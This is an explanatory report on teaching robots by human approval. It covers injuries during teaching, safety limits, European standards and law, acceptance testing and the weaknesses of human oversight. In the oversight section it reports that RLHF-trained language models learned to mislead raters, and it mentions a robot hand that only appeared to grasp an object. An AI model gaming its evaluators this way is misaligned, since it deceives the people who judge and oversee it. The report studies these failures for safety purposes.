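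A teacher can miss this kind of danger throughout the teaching if the people at risk aren't there. If they are present, their reactions may reveal it before anyone is hurt, for example when a visitor steps back every time the robot's arm swings round.

### Getting hurt while teaching

Some injuries happen before the teacher has any behaviour to approve. A robot that is still learning moves unpredictably, and the usual ways of teaching bring people within its reach. The woman holds the arm's wrist to demonstrate and grabs it when a mug tips. Vollmer and Hemion ran the Pepper study with the robot's collision avoidance disabled. The man with the bleeding nose had been intervening to save the robot from a fall.

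Accidents during testing show how violent these moments can be. In OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a humanoid under test moved so erratically that it knocked over the computer controlling it, and only cutting the power stopped it. The entry attributes the malfunction to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes another H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) reports that several humanoids lost control while teams prepared for a robot games and a conference, and some crashed into barriers.

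A robot can also hurt its teacher by doing what she asked. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a kick by a robot that was copying a person's movements, and calls it a malfunction. Landymore describes what seems to be the same video, in which the man was performing martial arts moves at the time. A robot that faithfully copies a kick will hit anyone standing in front of it, so this one may have been working as intended.

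### What an attentive teacher would notice

A defender of human judgement could reply that a fixed metric would have missed most of these dangers too. A metric that counts shelved mugs would not detect a cracked laptop, whereas a person in the room can object to something nobody anticipated. People heard the ball hit Pepper's cup when the cameras gave the swing a bad score. OpenAI's team spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated backflip, but the result was less elegant than a flip that a person taught in under an hour by comparing clips.

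The reply is strongest for unrated side effects. No list of measurements covers everything in a kitchen, and the woman already knows which of her things would break. But she has to look at more than the mug, and she is less likely to do that on the fiftieth trial than on the fifth. The reply also holds for facts hidden from where she sits if she can get up and check them, but not for things like force, which she can't see from anywhere.

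A teacher who watches closely may still not see a rare failure during the session, but she can notice near misses, which a count of successes and failures leaves out. Suppose the arm drops one mug in a thousand but visibly wobbles with one in 20. In 60 trials, she will probably see no drops, but she has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wobble. If the wobbles and the drops have the same cause, she has found the problem early. Watching for near misses doesn't help with a danger that gives no warning, such as what a robot might do the first time a person is in its path.

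The reply holds for bystanders only while they are present and the teacher is thinking about them. In Xiangyang, the person controlling the robot had the children in front of him. During teaching, an attentive person may see that a movement is going wrong and still react too slowly. Knox's software was based on the assumption that people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to a robot's actions. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 20 to 80 centimetres in that time.

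### What the incident reports establish

Few of the causes reported for these accidents would satisfy an accident investigator.

| Incident | Reported cause | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 in testing, reported May 2025 | Badly tuned rebalancing software | AI-written summary |
| Girl kicked in Xiangyang, November 2025 | The operator misjudged the distance and made a mistake | The museum's statement |
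| Spectator knocked over in Chengdu, February 2026 | The robot left its planned path | Describes the accident without explaining it |
| Man hit in the nose, February 2026 | A policy trained to stand up at any cost | Conjecture by someone who says he works for another robot company |
| Child hit in Shaanxi, reported March 2026 | The robot didn't detect the child | AI-written summary |
| Boy kicked in Urumqi, June 2026 | None | The cause is not established, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* |

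The Xiangyang explanation is the best supported, because the company that employed the operator deferred to the museum's account. The museum isn't neutral, though, since it says its contract makes the company primarily responsible for safety. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the same injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which fits poorly with an operator's mistake. The reports agree much more about the surroundings. In Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi, people were within reach of a moving robot, with no reported barrier between them.

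None of these reports attributes an injury to a teacher approving a learned policy too early. Most don't describe how the robot learned its movements, or whether anyone taught it through feedback. The closest claim is a criticism, quoted by Asia Business Daily, that companies had held public demonstrations "prematurely". It came from Chinese internet users, not an investigation, and it concerns the decision to put a robot in front of a crowd rather than when to stop teaching it.

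The Xiangyang museum says the robot was not giving a scheduled public performance. According to 紫牛新闻, the museum described the robot as still in training and rehearsal, while 中国新闻周刊 reports that it said this of the operator. In either version, the children were standing next to something the museum considered unfinished. The mother disputes this account and says the museum had advertised dancing with robots two months earlier. The museum replied that the advertisement showed different machines.

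This lack of evidence doesn't show that premature approval is harmless. Few households have a robot they taught themselves, and a cracked mug or a bruised finger is unlikely to reach the news. Reported incidents tend to involve crowds and cameras. Nobody counts the robot shows that end without an accident, so the reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

To trace an injury to a premature decision, an investigator would need to know who decided the robot was ready, what that person had seen it do, and which version of the policy was running when it hurt someone. The girl's family in Xiangyang asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report. Nine months after the accident, her mother said nobody had provided any of them.

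## Safety limits and acceptance tests that do not rely on the teacher's approval

Because a teacher can be satisfied with a dangerous robot, engineers can decide before the teaching starts what it may never do, and leave her to choose among the behaviours that remain. If $S$ is the set of behaviours that the engineers allow and $T$ is the set that satisfies the teacher, the robot may use only

$$S \cap T$$

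that is, behaviours in both sets. The teacher can rule out a safe movement because it annoys her, but her approval can't make an unsafe one acceptable. If the sets have nothing in common, for example because every speed that she finds quick enough is above the limit, more teaching won't help. The weakness of this arrangement is that it protects people only from dangers that the engineers thought of.

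### Gaits that engineers check first

Before anyone gets into Atalante, the exoskeleton from the CoSpar studies, engineers compute a library of gaits that should keep the wearer balanced without crutches. Software searches for movements that repeat stably from step to step, allowing for the jolt when each foot lands. The wearer then picks from the library by comfort, so they don't need to understand balance to avoid an unstable gait. But the calculation relies on a model of the machine and the wearer, so a gait that is stable in the model may not be stable if the wearer lurches sideways or steps on a loose rug.

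A stable gait can still feel awful. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, developed an algorithm that learns to avoid such gaits. CoSpar looks for a wearer's favourite gait, while ROIAL estimates how much the wearer likes gaits across the whole library, which gives it more reason to try bad ones. The library had 1,750 gaits, which differed in step length, step duration and how far the pelvis tilted in each of two directions. Each round goes as follows:

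1. The software picks 500 gaits at random. For each gait $a$ it estimates the value to the wearer, $\hat f(a)$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma(a)$.
2. It keeps only the gaits that satisfy

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\sigma(a) > b_1$$

where $b_1$ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad".

3. From these, it chooses the gait that should teach it the most.
4. The wearer walks, then rates the gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" means so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. The wearer can also say whether this gait was better than the last one.

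The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the software is. Suppose $b_1$ is 0 and a gait has an estimated value of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.45, the estimate plus $\lambda$ times the uncertainty is 0.08, which is above $b_1$, so the wearer may have to try the gait. If $\lambda$ is −0.45, the sum is −0.28 and the software avoids the gait. In simulations, the cautious setting led to fewer very bad gaits, and the software predicted ratings about as well as when it avoided nothing. For the experiments with people, however, the paper gives $\lambda$ as 0.45.

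ROIAL may still give a wearer a gait that feels unsafe. Li and colleagues accept this risk because an occasional bad gait is tolerable in their setting, largely because the engineers have already excluded unstable ones. Accepting the same risk would be reckless with a robot arm that learned which movements were unacceptable by hitting people. The algorithm also doesn't detect danger that the wearer can't feel, such as slow strain on a joint.

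There is also little evidence that its predictions are accurate. Three people without disabilities each tried 30 gaits, less than 2% of the library, and then ten more as a check. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating, but software that always predicted "neutral" would also be within one category of every rating except "very bad". The check left out every gait that the software predicted would be very bad, so it couldn't show how many acceptable gaits the software was wrongly avoiding.

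### Limits that hold whatever the robot has learned

Engineers can check 1,750 gaits in advance, but they can't list everything a neural network might do in response to camera images. A robot like the mug arm therefore needs safety limits that work while it is moving.

The simplest safety limit is a cap on speed. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so slowing an arm from 1 metre a second to 0.25 cuts the energy to a sixteenth. This works only if the cap applies to the part that hits someone. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while its gripper stays still, so a cap on the gripper's speed isn't enough.

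A slow arm can still crush a trapped finger, so it also needs a force limit. Software can estimate the force from joint sensors or motor current, and make the arm stop or give way when the estimate exceeds the limit. This protects people only if the estimate is accurate and the contact is blunt. If the arm pushes with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, the corner of a broken mug with a contact area of one square millimetre exerts 500 times the pressure of a pad of five square centimetres.

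With a *protective stop*, a sensor detects a person nearby and the arm halts before contact. The sensor has to detect the person at a distance of at least

$$d = v_p\left(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

where $v_p$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the arm's speed, $t$ is the time the system takes to react and $a$ is how hard the arm brakes. The first term is how far the person walks before the arm has stopped, and the other two are how far the arm travels. If someone approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre a second needs 68 centimetres. At 0.25 metres a second it needs 27. The calculation is worthless if the sensor looks over a toddler's head. Stopping also has to be safe in itself, and a humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over.

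Engineers can also restrict where the robot goes, with a fence or with a virtual wall in the software. A fence works even when the software is wrong. A virtual wall depends on the software having the arm's correct position, so if the clamp holding the arm slips ten centimetres along the table, the wall moves with it. The wall also has to allow for whatever the arm is holding.

A *safety filter* checks each command from the policy and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. To protect the woman's laptop, a filter could apply the rule

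$$\text{approach speed} \le \alpha\,(d - m)$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the laptop, $m$ is a margin and $\alpha$ sets how early the arm slows down. With a margin of 10 centimetres and $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1 metre a second from 60 centimetres away, at 0.2 from 20 centimetres, and not at all from 10. If the policy commands 0.5 metres a second at 20 centimetres, the filter passes on 0.2. The rule assumes that the filter knows where the laptop is, that the arm obeys quickly, and that a safe command always exists. An arm that is already moving too fast to brake may not have one.

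A safety filter can make a policy look better than it is, just as an operator who keeps rescuing a robot can, so the software should count how often the filter intervenes and show the teacher the number.

### What the international standards cover

Standards help engineers choose values for these limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including its design, commissioning, operation and maintenance. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists among the changes a new test that measures the maximum force of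 robots in one of the standard's two classes. Such a test suits learning robots because the maximum force their motors can produce doesn't depend on the policy.

The part on the robot itself excludes household products, service robots and aids for people with physical impairments, so it does not cover the kitchen arm or Atalante. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still current, and its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers personal and commercial robots and bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact with people.

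A third document, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to cover the requirements common to both kinds of robot, but it was still a working draft in April 2026. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. A factory can require training for everyone who works near an arm, but the woman can't require it of a two-year-old.

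### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must determine how people will use a machine and might predictably misuse it, then identify the hazards and estimate how severe and how likely each injury is. They must remove a hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and warn users about any remaining risk. If a machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, they must also assess the hazards they can foresee from that evolution.

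Several requirements bear directly on teaching:

- A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes the learning phase.
- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe.
- An emergency stop is a backup for other protection, not a substitute for it.
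- If people need to run the machine with a protective device off, hazardous movements must normally require sustained pressure on a control and take place under reduced risk.

Under the fourth requirement, a teacher ready to press a stop button is not enough protection. The fifth would apply to anyone who taught a commercial robot with its collision avoidance switched off, as the Pepper researchers did. The movement space in the first requirement is easy to enforce with a wall, but the "defined task" is much harder to specify when a robot is sold on its ability to learn tasks its maker never thought of.

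The regulation is strictest about machine learning that performs a safety function. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" keeps people safe, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. A learned policy that only moves mugs, while a conventional sensor and brake protect people, doesn't trigger this requirement, so manufacturers have a reason to keep learning out of the safety functions.

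It isn't clear which systems count as self-evolving. A camera system that recognises people with a fixed neural network doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing company Intertek, argues that the term may include pre-trained models that adapt during operation. Even if the camera system doesn't count, it belongs to another listed category, devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow official standards covering all the relevant requirements. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations complained about the uncertainty and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. Trade unions opposed the delay, and by March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason. The official guide might settle the question, but IBF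 Solutions reports that only draft chapters were available in October 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, stopped the detailed requirements of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They are right to worry about the missing record, but the same amendment also postpones the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date, and the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning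 machines still start in January 2027. The greater risk is that the Commission writes weak requirements or writes them late.

### When the user's teaching changes the behaviour

Suppose the woman teaches her robot arm a new movement and it hits a visitor. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The modification can be digital, but it counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls.

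Ordinary teaching of a robot sold to be taught does not meet the first condition, because the manufacturer planned for it. The manufacturer therefore keeps its duties, and should have made sure that teaching couldn't remove the limits. A café owner who teaches the same arm to slice bread, and has to rewire its safety controls to add a guard, could legally become its manufacturer and have to assess the whole machine again. The woman would not, even if she did the same, because the regulation exempts non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use.

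The definition doesn't cover every change that makes the arm more dangerous. If the café owner teaches the arm to swing hot coffee over customers' heads instead of shelving empty mugs, the danger increases. But if the arm needs no new guard, the change isn't a substantial modification, and the regulation doesn't make the owner a manufacturer. The kitchen arm may fall outside the regulation, because the regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover. It also excludes machines designed specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

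The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation separately. According to the *EU AI Act and Machinery Compliance Dossier*, an unofficial guide, the directive can treat software and AI as products, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy a technology, not with workers. This is fair to a forklift driver, who didn't choose the brakes, but it is less helpful in the kitchen, where the woman both deploys the arm and works beside it. Responsibility could reasonably be divided according to what each party controls. The manufacturer would be responsible for the safety limits, since the woman can't inspect them, and she would be responsible for what she teaches the arm within those limits and for who is in the room.

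Either way, an investigator needs records. The Machinery Regulation requires learning machines to be able to record the decisions of their safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of safety-software versions must be kept for five. But the manufacturer has to produce these records only for the authorities, so the rule wouldn't have given the girl's family in Xiangyang a right to see them. The records also cover only safety software, which probably doesn't include a policy that only moves mugs. The woman would have to keep her own record of what she taught and when.

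### An acceptance procedure for the mug arm

No standard includes a ready-made test for the woman's kitchen, but she could use the same ideas to design one and have her brother run it.

1. Before the teaching, she writes down the intended use: empty mugs, this table, this shelf, an adult in the kitchen. She adds the misuse that she can foresee, such as somebody handing the arm a full cup, and lists every way the arm could hurt someone or break something. She gives each hazard a pass mark.
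2. Her brother tests the limits before she puts her own hands near the moving arm. He drives it by remote control as hard and as fast as it will go, because a taught movement might never reach the limits.
3. She teaches the arm until she is satisfied.
4. She turns learning off and saves the policy under a name, together with the settings of all the limits.
5. Her brother, who hasn't watched the teaching, tests that policy. He draws the mug and its position at random for each trial. He then tries ten awkward cases of his own and records them separately, so that they don't distort the success rate.
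6. They accept the arm only if it meets every pass mark.

| Hazard | Protection | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm crushes a finger | Force limit | Trap a force gauge under the gripper in ten places | Every reading is below the manufacturer's limit for contact with a child |
| Someone walks into its path | Sensor and protective stop | Push a toddler-sized doll towards it, ten times from each of four sides | It stops short of the doll all 40 times |
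| It hits the laptop | Virtual wall | Steer it at the wall 20 times, holding the largest mug | Neither arm nor mug crosses the wall |
| The power fails while it is carrying a mug | Brakes in the joints and gripper | Cut the power ten times | It holds the mug and doesn't restart by itself |
| It drops or breaks a mug | The policy | 93 random trials | At most one failure |

The mug test accepts an arm that might fail up to 5% of the time, which is tolerable for mugs but not for a child's hand. Trials alone aren't enough to test for the more serious hazards. To show that the arm hits a person in fewer than one approach in 10,000, her brother would need about 30,000 trials without a hit, which would take 19 days of nonstop testing at the home-built arm's pace. He instead bases his tests of the limits on how each limit works. If the motors can't push harder than a certain force, he can learn more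 from a few careful measurements than from thousands of gentle demonstrations.

Separate pass marks prevent a good result on one hazard from making up for a bad result on another. They also make a good arm more likely to fail. An arm with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. If it fails one, her brother shouldn't average the scores. He can find out why it failed, fix the cause and repeat that whole test.

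Suppose the doll test fails from the left, where the fridge blocks the sensor. They move the sensor and repeat all 40 approaches, and the arm stops every time. Forty clean stops cannot rule out a failure rate of about 7%, so she also puts a child gate across the kitchen door and runs the arm only when the gate is shut. After the teaching, the arm shelves 92 of the 93 mugs and passes. But in one of the awkward cases, her brother hangs a tea towel over the edge of the shelf, and the arm drags it to the floor with two mugs. She can teach the arm about towels and start the 93 trials again, or she can add "no towels on the shelf" to the conditions of use.

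They record the name of the policy, the results, who ran the tests, and which conditions they didn't test. The untested conditions include full mugs, wet mugs, the kitchen after dark, two people at the table, and the cat. Anyone who wants to use the arm in one of those conditions has to test it there first.

If she later teaches the arm to handle bowls, her brother has to repeat the mug trials with bowls added. The force test remains valid as long as nobody has changed the hardware or the settings, but he has to repeat the wall test if the bowls stick out further than the largest mug.

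## Human oversight after teaching has stopped

Three weeks after the arm passed her brother's tests, the woman leaves it to shelve mugs while she cooks. She approved it once, based on completed trials, but oversight is a continuing job. Somebody has to know what the arm is doing now and be able to stop it.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively:

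- *Causal power*: some action within her reach would prevent the harm. She needs the authority to take it and a control that works.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it.
- *Self-control*: she can actually carry out the action, which rules out someone who is asleep, distracted or too slow.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to prevent the harm.

A supervisor prevents an accident only if she notices the danger, chooses the right response, and completes it in time, so small weaknesses at each step add up. If she succeeds at each step in nine out of ten of the cases that reach it, she prevents only 73% of the accidents.

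The woman's decision to stop teaching looks quite good on some of these conditions and poor on others.

| What she needs | When she closes the teaching app | Three weeks later, when the arm swings towards her child |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The trials she watched | Whatever she can see from the stove |
| Understanding | A guess about untested cases, often too generous | The same guess |
| Time | All evening | Perhaps a second |
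| Authority | Complete | Complete, though a babysitter may hesitate |
| Means to intervene | She can refuse to use the arm | A stop button, if she can reach it |

Approval is a weak form of oversight, even when it is given carefully. A person approving a robot arm has plenty of time and power to intervene, but she doesn't know what will go wrong. By the time she finds out, she may have only a second to act.

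It is weaker still when the teacher is also the judge. She tends to test what she taught, so her tests miss the same cases as her lessons. Her standard may have dropped during an evening of broken mugs. She also wants the arm to be finished, which makes the fourth condition somewhat harder to meet. In ordinary software development, the developer, the tester and the user are usually different people, but Baraka and colleagues point out that these roles overlap when people teach robots. When her brother tested the arm, the developer and the tester were different people again for one evening.

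People who rate language models' answers have a similar problem, and Baraka and colleagues mention training on such ratings as a case where harm could result if people teach differently from how developers assume. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but not more often correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the same weakness. The woman can walk over to the shelf and look, but someone judging a long program may have no check that quick.

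### Watching a machine that nearly always works

A teacher who approves a robot arm too hastily could try to compensate by monitoring it afterwards. Experiments on supervising automation suggest that she won't monitor it well, particularly if it rarely makes mistakes.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people operate a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. People were supposed to catch any faults the software missed. The software's reliability was constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught about 82% of the missed faults when the reliability varied but only about 33% when it was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they did it very efficiently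 in both conditions.

The people in the constant group could evidently spot a fault, but they had other work to do and little reason to check on the software. A woman cooking dinner beside a consistent robot arm is in a similar position. She will watch an arm that drops one mug in five more closely than one that drops one in a thousand, so improving the policy can make its overseer worse at catching the faults that remain.

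People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided each of 26 people to a room, and for half of them it did this badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

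These people were trying to escape, not supervising a robot, and some may have assumed that a robot in a burning building had been put there to help. The result doesn't mean that everyone will defer to a kitchen arm, but it is a good reason not to rely on people remembering a robot's past failures as a safeguard.

Even an overseer who responds may respond late. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take back control. The drivers took between about two and 26 seconds. Nothing dangerous was happening, so the slowest responses don't show what people would do in an emergency. But even in two seconds, a car at that speed travels 63 metres. A robot arm limited to 0.25 metres a second travels half a metre in the same time, which is another reason to limit its speed.

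Employers can improve the overseer's job to some extent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work meaningful and helping overseers master it, partly because satisfied overseers may be more likely to have the right intentions. This advice comes from design workshops and a theory of work, so it is unknown how many extra accidents such overseers would prevent.

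### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Companies with many machines have largely stopped having people watch each one continuously. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

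Companies differ in what they let their remote staff do. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff can give advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody responds to a truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can't drive it faster than 10.

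When a Waymo car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request to whichever qualified human agent is free. The software uses or rejects the agent's answer, and the agent returns to the pool. Waymo told Senator Markey that this takes seconds, that the software usually resolves its question before the answer arrives, and that the arrangement isn't designed to avoid collisions.

A remote agent can't react quickly enough to prevent a sudden collision. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 if the agent is abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers two metres in 150 milliseconds and 40 metres in three seconds. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child while braking from 17 miles an hour, and the child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the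 remote agent helped after the collision by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

The cars may well handle the vast majority of situations alone, but the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars, which Human Progress cites as evidence, is weak support for this. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 12,600 requests an hour, or about four per car. The actual number of requests would show how often the cars need help, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

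The same report criticises the companies for delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. The research it cites on the danger of a 300-millisecond delay is about remote driving, and such a delay matters much less when someone is advising a car that has already stopped.

An incident in Austin, Texas, suggests that a remote agent's wrong answer can be a bigger problem than a slow one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

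Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images. The lack of a licence seems unlikely, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's agents with foreign licences work overseas. Either way, the agent had a clear question to answer and the power to prevent the violation. The car had already done the right thing, and human oversight made the outcome worse. The software was also supposed to reject unsafe advice but failed to do so.

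Remote supervision of home robots has so far been much more direct. When 1X launched its humanoid NEO in October 2025, every task needed a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras, according to DroneXL (2025). Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators in virtual-reality headsets who move the robot during hours that the owner schedules. An operator moving a robot's hands can attend to only one robot, so she has far more control than a Waymo agent, but she is there only during the scheduled hours. 1X says these sessions also help NEO learn, so the operator is teaching a robot already at work in somebody's home.

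A question-and-answer system like Waymo's would be cheaper for a household, but it covers only situations that the software flags as uncertain. The dancing robot that hit a child in Shaanxi reportedly hadn't detected the child, so it would not have sent a question.

### What must continue after release

Since neither the woman nor a remote agent can watch every movement, she needs a few routines that don't depend on constant attention.

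The first is to watch for conditions that nobody tested. She and her brother listed these, including wet mugs, a dark kitchen and the cat. Some are easy to check for automatically. A light sensor could keep the arm from starting in the dark. For the others, she can put the list on the fridge, where a babysitter will see it too.

She should also keep counting failures, including the mugs she had to rescue. This takes only a pencil mark for each mug that goes wrong.

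Before she starts using the arm, she should decide how many failures would make her resume training. For example, she could check the mugs in blocks of 100, which is ten days' work for the arm, and stop using it if four or more in a block go wrong.

| Share of mugs the arm really drops | Chance that a block of 100 reopens training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 99% |

If an arm becomes much worse, the rule will probably catch it within ten days. However, an arm that drops only 1% of mugs has about an even chance of setting off at least one false alarm over a year. Each false alarm means an evening of testing for her, which seems acceptable.

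The first time the arm touches a person unexpectedly or crosses the virtual wall around the laptop, she should stop using it that day and find out why. Counting to four before stopping could let someone get hurt.

She should choose these rules in advance because people find reasons to carry on once a machine is in use. The Austin school district reported that several Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, and asked the company to suspend driving while school buses were running. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when its software has demonstrably broken the rules of the road. A criterion published before the first incident would have given both sides a standard for judging whether Waymo should stop. Without one, the decision was left to Waymo, which would lose money by stopping.

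Approval should lapse when the policy changes, because her brother tested only one saved version. With continual learning, that would mean repeating the 93 mug trials after every nightly update, which nobody will do because they take almost an hour and a half. It is better to let the arm collect experience while it runs the approved policy, then train and test a new version every month or two. If the new version fails, she keeps the old one.

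The approval should also cover the people involved. A month before the January incident, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB is still investigating the cause of the incident, but a test of the software alone could easily have missed a wrong answer from a remote agent. If a company changes the questions its agents receive or the number of cars each agent covers, it has changed the system and should test it again. Handing the kitchen arm over to a babysitter is the same kind of change.

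### What Article 14 requires

European law treats oversight as something that happens while a system is running. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system "during the period in which the AI system is in use". A teacher's approval before use can't satisfy this by itself. The system's provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

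- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it does
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The organisation using the system must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. A household has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use.

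The list covers most of what an overseer needs, but it has no separate item for time. A working stop button doesn't help someone who needs two seconds to use it and has only one. The second item is also weaker than it looks, because people can know they over-rely on machines and still do it.

The European Union changed the dates and the scope in July 2026. The rules that apply to a robot now depend on what kind of product it is.

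| Robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm, or another robot that counts as machinery | No. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Medical exoskeleton or toy robot | Yes, if it counts as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as assessing students or job applicants | Yes, with some exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
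| Driverless car | No. Separate vehicle laws apply | None under Article 14 |

A product in the first two rows is high-risk only if both the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product is of a kind that requires an outside assessment. Software that only adds convenience isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The failure of a policy that moves a heavy arm might endanger people, but most arms wouldn't require an outside assessment and so still wouldn't be high-risk. The British government expects few machines to qualify as high-risk at present, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

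The Commission still has to write requirements for machinery, and these must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act as well as the Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission does this properly, a manufacturer of high-risk machines will have to keep collecting evidence for as long as customers use the machines.

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. If retraining a medical exoskeleton's policy doesn't count as a significant change, the company could replace most of what determines the machine's behaviour and still be exempt.

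### Who takes the blame

Some critics think that putting a human in charge can make matters worse, because it gives people somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame despite having had little control over what the machine did, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

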